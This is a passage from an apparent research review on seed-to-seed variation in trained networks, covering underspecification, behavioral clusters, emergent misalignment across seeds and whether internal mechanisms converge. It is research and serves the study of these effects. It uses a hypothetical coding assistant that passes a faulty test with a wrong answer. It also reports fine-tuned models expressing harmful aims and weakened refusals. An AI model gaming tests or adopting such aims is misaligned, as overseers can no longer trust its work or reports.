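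On test examples from the same source, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to expose a shortcut called lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The shortcut works often enough on ordinary examples but fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object: "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

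Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0%, where the run took the shortcut every time, to 66.2%. The mean was 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. The 6.9% disagreement on familiar data put little limit on this variation, because the bound on disagreement reaches 100% once some inputs become about 15 times as common.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that the seed determines which one a model reaches. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were also repeated. People later cited the result in arguments about whether training could produce deceptive models, though BERT is tiny by current standards and the experiment tested only grammar.

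### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gave this situation its usual name. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which one it returns.

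Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days T that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/T. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/T, but not β or T separately.

For example, β = 0.3 with T = 10 and β = 0.6 with T = 2.5 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the peak depends on the product βT, which is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the first version predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 6%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two unknowns by gradient descent to data generated from the model itself, so the model's form was exactly right. The predicted peaks still varied by orders of magnitude, depending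 on the starting value of T.

They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times from scratch on the ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained starting point. They tested both on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in different settings and positions. The table gives the average disagreement between two runs.

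| Network | All of ImageNet | ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT, fine-tuned from one base | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

The last two columns are the fair comparison, and disagreement more than doubles between them for both networks. Accuracy would not have revealed this, because runs with equal scores can behave differently on unfamiliar tests, just as they can on familiar ones. The ResNet-50 runs averaged 25.9% on ObjectNet with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two of them disagreed on half the images.

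A good result on one unfamiliar test also does not reliably predict a good result on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested the language models OLMo2 and OPT on several unfamiliar datasets throughout fine-tuning and removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could explain. The remaining scores on the same two datasets could rise and fall together in one model but move in opposite directions in another. A developer who finds that training runs behave alike on unfamiliar programming languages has therefore learned little about whether they behave alike on faulty tests.

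Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, proposed a measure of how underspecified a task is. It is based on the largest set of models, among those an architecture can express, that all have low error on the training and validation data but almost always give different answers from one another on the new distribution. The degree of underspecification is the volume of this set divided by the volume of all the models the architecture can express. Read literally, the definition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks it addresses, because at least two of any three models must agree on any given input. In practice, Teney and colleagues count how many accurate models they can train while forcing each to rely on different features. They conclude that scores on familiar data can't show which model will do best on new data without further assumptions about the task.

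### Agreement on the wrong behavior

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong solution. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, sometimes using information that wasn't in the photograph. A network that used the ink was therefore more accurate on such photographs than one that ignored it, so training favored using the ink under any seed. But the network was meant to help make the diagnosis, before any doctor had marked the skin.

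In a structural conflict of this kind, every run fails in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining with new seeds and looking for differences, so their method would miss this failure.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the BERT runs on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't entail that the senators helped the managers. None of the 100 runs scored above 4%, so they converged almost perfectly on the wrong answer, even though they differed widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

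Low variation between seeds therefore shows that the recipe determines a behavior, whether or not that behavior is intended. The company could retrain its coding assistant a hundred times and get a hundred models that behave like Birch, all returning the wrong sales-tax figure to pass the faulty test. An agent might likewise pursue an unintended goal under every seed. To find such a fault, the company needs a test for which it knows the right answer, because comparing the runs won't reveal it.

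### Whether runs fall into clusters

Hebbar and Hubinger asked whether the outcomes of different runs spread over a continuous range or fall into a few types. Several experiments with small networks have found outcomes that fall into types. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Every training question fit two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for example. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives a garbled question beginning "Doesn't my unicorn".

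All the runs scored 100% on familiar sentences. On sentences that separate the rules, every run that stabilized finished at either 0% or 100%, so it had adopted one rule completely. In the other runs, accuracy on these sentences kept rising and falling during training, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed at 100%. The clusters at 0% and 100% are clear only when the unstable runs are excluded.

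In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, varying the seeds, the number of layers and other hyperparameters. A network could classify the training strings by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they fell into three clusters based on their behavior on strings with equal numbers and bad nesting. One cluster followed the counting rule and another followed the nesting rule.

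The networks in the remaining cluster classified strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on others. If so, even a correct account of how a model handles familiar inputs could fail to predict what it does with new ones.

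The 100 fine-tuned BERT models also fall into groups, though the groups are less sharply separated. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss stayed low when both models came from the same group and rose when they came from different groups. Models in the smaller group tended to treat sentences as unordered collections of words, whereas those in the larger group used shortcuts that required some sensitivity to syntax. Models near the boundary showed intermediate behavior. The groups also differed somewhat on familiar data.

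Juneja and colleagues also followed the groups through training on a separate task, recognizing paraphrases. Some models near the border moved into the larger group, while those near the center of either group became more firmly settled in it. In this case, a model's position partway through training did help predict where it ended up.

### What scale and varied data change

Increasing model size can make training runs more alike or less alike, depending on what the models are learning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the question-formation task with 80 seeds per configuration. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on the sentences that separate the rules, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks differed more from one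 another because they applied their rules more consistently.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to pretrain large models many times, so they approximated it by replacing the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 language models with random weights. They then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of chance. All runs of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. The smaller model's failing group also disappeared when MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the data.

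The split did not appear in training loss. The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while losses on MMLU questions were irregularly clustered. But because the training data included MMLU questions, this experiment measures whether a model picks up a rare skill more than how it handles a new kind of input.

Skills also became more reliable with scale in models pretrained from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia language models of the five sizes used in PolyPythias, again with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

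These results are consistent if convergence depends on how many solutions are available. There is essentially one way to continue a repeated sequence correctly, so a model with enough capacity will usually find it. When two rules fit the training data equally well, extra capacity lets each run learn one of them thoroughly but doesn't determine which. The evidence for the two-rule case comes from small networks and an artificial grammar, so it may not apply to large models, whose training data contain far more clues about which rule is right.

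As training data become more varied, variation between runs can rise before it falls. Qin and colleagues measured variety by the number of distinct sentence structures in part of the training data. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the models memorized the structures and couldn't handle new ones. Between 5 and 20, many runs were unstable and results were inconsistent across seeds. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on a general rule.

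The rule the runs settled on depended on how many sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Without such sentences in the training data, none of the 50 seeds produced the hierarchical rule. When only 1% of the added sentences were of this kind, making the added sentences more varied led the runs to converge on the incorrect linear rule. Adding variety to the training data may therefore make a developer's models more consistent without improving them.

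### Runs that share a base model

Developers often fine-tune a single pretrained model many times, so they don't see the variation that different pretraining seeds would cause. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the variation from both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a model with five seeds and fine-tuned each result with five more, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points.

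The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each request and used a reward model to choose the best. This pushes the reward model toward unfamiliar inputs, because the winning response is often one that it overrates. With 16 responses per request, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reward models scored a winner higher if they came from the same pretraining run as the model that chose it. Using larger reward models did not eliminate this difference.

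Reward models with a shared base agree more, partly because they make the same mistakes. Using different bases didn't remove every shared mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against a combined score from five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and the assistants still overused formulaic answers. Summaries became too long when the score rewarded quality and too short when it rewarded factual accuracy.

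Sharing a base model doesn't remove variation either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a language model with about 2 billion parameters and trained only the final layer, whose 2,048 weights produce the reward. Separately trained copies of this layer still gave substantially different rewards to the same responses.

There is less evidence on larger models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, they are expensive to fine-tune, so comparisons across several seeds are rare. The available results are mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the share of questions the model never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Changing the seed had a larger effect than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. Yet all three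 models reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length.

The spread was much smaller in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), where researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three seeds. At the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.5 percentage points on tests of code, science, truthfulness and other subjects outside mathematics. In all three runs, the score on a truthfulness test fell early in training, from 94.4% to an average of 49.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and then rose to 81.4%.

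Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset and found a substantial increase in harmful responses in every case. The size of the increase depended on the seed, and in the most extreme case a 1-billion-parameter model had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82. A company could predict from such results that fine-tuning will do some damage, but would still have to test the model it plans to release.

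### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it express harmful aims when answering unrelated questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is off-distribution behavior, since the training examples contained only code. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) tested how reliably it appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

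Seven of the 12 models showed no statistically significant effect with either seed. For the other five, the table shows how many points insecure code lowered the rating relative to secure code. Asterisks mark significant effects.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
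| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the top two models and inconsistent in the other three. This probably overstates the contrast. An effect can be significant with one seed and not with the other even if its size barely differs between them, and the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, a "consistent" model, differ more between seeds than those for any other model in the table.

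Two seeds are also too few to find a minority outcome. If 30% of a recipe's runs were Birches and the rest Alders, two runs would be the same type 58% of the time. If 5% were Birches, even three runs would include no Birches 86% of the time.

Significant misalignment appeared consistently across seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. If that pattern holds, larger models converge more reliably in this setting, but on the harmful outcome. The evidence comes from very few models, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is a partial exception.

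The outcome also depends on when training stops. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any misalignment. Two snapshots of the same run can therefore be almost equally good at the task but behave very differently elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for better-aligned solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with the first result, because stopping early usually sacrifices a little task performance. Together, the results suggest that, for these recipes, choosing when to stop training gives more control over misalignment than choosing the seed or learning schedule.

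Two training runs with the same overall rate of misalignment may still behave differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different rates of each kind.

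## Internal mechanism

Two training runs may produce models that behave alike but compute their answers differently. Whether the models share a mechanism depends on how closely one compares them.

The strictest comparison is between weights. Reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention that rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron can also leave the outputs unchanged. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling everything that goes into it doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the change. A fair comparison of weights has to match up the neurons and allow for rescaling first.

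A looser comparison is between representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that produce similar activity in one also produce similar activity in the other. Researchers can also compare features, the properties of the input that this activity encodes. Alder and Birch, the two coding assistants, might both encode whether a variable is a number or text, but in different neurons.

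Circuits can match in some respects but not others. An attention head is a component that selectively gathers information from earlier tokens. Suppose Alder and Birch each have one that finds where a variable last received a value. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which two such heads could correspond: they could do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to the same kinds of component, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott treats the first as the minimum and the others as further evidence that the heads are alike.

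The loosest comparison is between abstract algorithms, which are general plans that leave the details open. For example, two programs might both search a maze by checking every nearby square before any distant one, but store their lists of squares in different data structures. They use the same algorithm, though their machine code differs.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers often study these questions with modular addition because the task is simple enough to analyze fully and they can train hundreds of networks on it. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

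Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on this task with p = 59. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, with the number a at

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers are in order around the circle, while with k = 17 each number is 17 places further around than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

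Nanda and colleagues had already described a network that appeared to work like a clock. It added the angles of the two numbers with the standard formulas

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb.

It then gave each candidate answer c the score

clock score = cos w(a + b − c),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This method requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

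Zhong and colleagues found networks that apparently used a different method, which needs no such multiplication. A pizza network averages the two points. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore average to points on one line through the center of the circle, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices. The network still has to work out which line the average lies on, and the average can fall on either side of the center. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. With t = w(a + b)/2, this gives approximately cos w(a + b), multiplied by the distance of the average from the center. A similar step gives the sine, and the final score is

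pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

On a clock face, 3 and 5 sit at 90° and 150°. Their average points toward 120°, and doubling that gives 240°, the position of 8. The numbers 1 and 7 also add up to 8, but they sit opposite each other, so their average is the center and every candidate scores zero. The same happens with 2 and 8, which add up to 10. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the most nearly opposite pairs the extra factor in the pizza score is only about 0.03.

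Using several circles solves the problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network's accuracy was 100% with six circles but fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one.

The clock and pizza algorithms' scores differ only in the factor that depends on a − b, so this factor can be used to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights. The right answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network and much less in the ordinary one. For each of three circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

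Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on the training setup. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, and found that the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher share.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how often it appears probably depends on the training recipe and on how strictly one defines a circle.

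### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

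The theorem splits 91 into 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and can't be split. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate sets instead, made up of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. In their model, the input to a first-layer neuron is

cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t),

where s and t are fixed for that neuron. The neuron is most active when a is near s and b is near t on its circle, in which case a + b is near s + t. The neuron then raises the scores of candidates near s + t. Neurons with another frequency arrange the numbers in a different order, so they favor a different set of candidates. The right answer is in all of these sets, while a wrong answer is usually missing from some.

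If the network uses m frequencies f₁ to f_m, the total score of candidate c is roughly

Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p), summed over the m frequencies.

The right answer scores m, because every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer some cosines are small or negative. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

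m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 59, a probability of 90% and a lead of one tenth of the maximum score, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. If p were a hundred times larger, nine would do.

The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same logarithmic way, whether the networks had constant attention, ordinary attention or none. In a wide range of networks, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves like those in the model without lowering accuracy. In transformers with several layers, though, the later layers needed more complicated waves than the first.

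On this account, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the implementations differ. They examined first-layer neurons that shared a frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' activity. Plotted in those dimensions, the points filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, whereas a clock would have put them on the edge of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

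Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a fairly loose standard of sameness. They also trained a network that receives the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of their sum. Its neurons' activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to describe. They count this as the same class of representation as the disc, because adding the coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

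The disc also does not fully explain the earlier result. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores, not the first layer, and their two networks' scores depended on a − b to very different degrees. Two networks with similar first layers can still differ in how later layers use their output.

The right level of detail depends on what one wants to predict. McCracken and colleagues' description is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use. But one has to know whether a network's scores depend on a − b to predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged. With only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't vary with a − b.

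### The same ability in different places

Language models are too complicated for a full analysis of this kind, but researchers can compare particular attention heads across seeds. Trott looked for heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one, in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The measure was the average share of a head's attention that went to the previous token, on ten English stories. For a head whose attention from token i to token j is A(i, j), that share over n tokens is

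R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

In every model, the strongest of these heads developed at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the runs, with no information about seed or size, explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more fully. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then stay high will be strongly correlated. There were also few snapshots after step 1,000, so the experiment could not have detected small differences in timing after that point.

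The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for a more meaningful ability, distinguishing the senses of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two representations of the ambiguous word and compared it with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this ability improved sharply at similar points in training. Attention to the word that indicated the sense ("marinated" or "friendly") also changed most at similar times, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to that word most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

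A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, but its layer matters. Layer 4 receives the output of layer 3, so a head in layer 4 can use information that a head in layer 3 can't. Heads in different layers may still do the same job. Suppose a developer finds that a head in layer 3 of Alder tracks whether a test is faulty, and builds a monitor that reads that head. The monitor could fail on Birch even if Birch has an equivalent head, because that head might be in layer 4.

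The evidence that these heads do the same job is also incomplete. When Rivière and Trott disabled two layer-3 heads in the main release of the model, its ability to distinguish senses fell by more than when they disabled other heads in the layer. They didn't repeat this on the nine seeds, which they compared only by where the heads attended. In the original sentences, the helpful word always came immediately before the ambiguous one. When the researchers inserted words between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", so it may be just a previous-token head that happens to be useful for these sentences.

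Disabling individual heads reveals less in larger models. In the same kind of test on six heads of the 410-million-parameter model, the effect was about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads could perform the same function.

### A shared plan with different parts

A comparison of whole networks found more agreement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work had identified the heads that let each model continue a repeated pattern. Some of these heads attend to the previous token, and induction heads in the next layer use the result to find what followed the current token earlier in the text.

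| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

How the heads are numbered is arbitrary, so differences in numbering don't matter. But the models from seeds 1 and 4 use two heads for each step where those from seeds 2 and 3 use one, and renumbering can't remove that difference. The four models therefore have the same circuit only if the comparison covers the kinds of head and how they connect, but ignores how many there are.

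Wang and colleagues compared the models' overall organization using susceptibility. For each head and token, susceptibility measures whether small changes to the head's weights that hurt the model overall also hurt the model's prediction of that token. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head, and they drew a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

The four finished maps looked very similar. Word endings lay along one side and repeated patterns along the other, and spaces that followed many other spaces formed a fin that stuck out. But the runs reached this result by somewhat different routes. The fin's tokens broke away from the main body of the map during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

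The likeness is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues judged it mostly by eye, and the program that draws the maps can distort distances. In seed 1, about 95% of the variation lay along a single dimension, which reflects how far all the heads together support or oppose a prediction. Much of the resemblance could come from that dimension alone. The researchers also don't know how the models handle long runs of spaces, so the models could have similar fins without performing similar computations.

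### The same features in different encodings

The grokking experiments mentioned earlier compare features. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail for two tasks. The training recipes differed only in the size of the initial weights. Networks with small initial weights learned steadily, while those with large ones grokked.

In one task, networks had to distinguish ordered from disordered patterns in a 16-by-16 grid of up and down arrows, a standard physical model of a magnet. A network could use the energy, which depends on how many neighboring arrows disagree, or the magnetization, which depends on how many more arrows point one way than the other. After both kinds of training, the activity of every neuron in the final layer closely tracked the energy. The researchers encouraged this by including training examples that a network using magnetization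 would misclassify. The agreement therefore shows that both kinds of training find the better feature when the data favor it, but it doesn't show what happens when two features work equally well.

The other task was modular addition with p = 113. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how far each neuron specialized in a single frequency. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the strengths of the waves in a neuron's weights, the measure is

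Σ W⁴ / (Σ W²)².

The measure is 1 for a neuron that uses a single wave and 1/2 for one that uses a sine and cosine equally. It averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so most neurons in both kinds of network specialized in one frequency. It doesn't show whether the two networks used the same frequencies, so "the same features" here means features of the same kind.

The networks differed in how compactly they encoded these features. The researchers set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. On modular addition, some of the steadily trained networks stayed accurate with many more weights removed than the grokked ones. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. *Same features, different encodings*, the talk on this work, reports differences in encoding efficiency of up to an order of magnitude.

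The most extreme case, though, is a flawed example of the same features in a different encoding, because the features themselves seem to have been breaking down. It required a stronger penalty on large weights, under which the measure of specialization fell by almost a factor of ten. The less extreme steadily trained networks are better evidence, but their advantage disappeared with larger training batches, and the magnet task showed no clear pattern of this kind.

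### When one network has several explanations

Researchers know which features to look for in simple tasks but usually not in a language model, so they often use a sparse autoencoder to find candidates. This is a second network, trained on the activity inside the language model. It learns a long list of features and describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether this tool gives the same list twice. They kept the language model and the training data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one list with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the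 same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.)

For the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 42% of the features were shared between lists of about 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared between lists of 131,000. Even across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical list appeared in none of the other lists.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had an unrelated meaning. Agreement was higher with shorter feature lists, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Earlier researchers who used that older type on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

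Each comparison in this experiment used only one language model, so it can't show that language models differ, but it does affect how to interpret comparisons between them. Suppose a company trains an autoencoder on Alder and another on Birch and finds that 30% of the features match. Two autoencoders trained on Alder alone might agree no better, so the company would need their match rate as a baseline before treating the 30% as evidence of different mechanisms. Paulo and Belrose also conclude that an autoencoder's list of features is one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not the complete set of features the model uses.

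Circuits raise the same problem. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking that the output stays the same. To test a proposed algorithm, they can copy an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined whether such tests pick out a single explanation. It used very small networks trained on logical functions, which allowed a systematic search through the possible explanations.

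The tests did not single out one explanation. Several circuits in one network could reproduce its behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the copying test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. In statistical terms, the explanation was not identifiable, meaning that even complete data on the network would not determine it.

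A network can contain two different mechanisms that compute the same function. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A network with spare neurons might contain the parts for both methods. If a researcher disables everything outside either set of parts, the network still gives the right answers, so both sets pass this test.

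Different reported mechanisms therefore may not reflect a real difference between models. Suppose one team explains how Alder locates faults and another team gives a different explanation for Birch. Both explanations might fit both assistants, and each team may have reported the one it happened to find first. The teams can check this by testing each explanation on both assistants. A difference is well supported only if each explanation fits the assistant it was proposed for and fails on the other.

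Zhong and colleagues did part of this when they tried both formulas on the pizza network. The clock formula described that network wrongly but still explained about 75% of its variation, so someone who had tried only that formula might have accepted it.

Méloux and colleagues worked with tiny networks, so their results don't show how many explanations a large model's behavior allows. They also discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that correctly predicts what the network will do after a change. But finding a different explanation of this kind for each of two runs doesn't show that the runs have different mechanisms, because a single explanation might fit both.

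### Whether representations converge with scale

Huh and colleagues made the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from text and another from images. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are better able to find a good representation, and that training favors simple representations.

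Huh and colleagues measured similarity across such different networks by comparing each item's nearest neighbors. For each picture in a captioned collection, they found the pictures whose representations were closest in the image model and those whose captions were closest in the language model, then measured how far the two sets overlapped. The overlap with image models was greater for more capable language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete overlap. If each set held 10 of 1,000 items, chance alone would give about 0.01. The overlap is therefore far greater than unrelated models would produce, but most of the neighbors still differ.

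The hypothesis predicts that larger models will be more alike, and the seed studies offer some support. In Trott's data, pairs of larger models developed their previous-token heads along more similar curves, which Trott calls possibly consistent with the hypothesis. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models came closer together late in training. But neither result measures representations directly, and both come from small models.

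Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that common scores of similarity between networks' representations rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of the representations, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remained.

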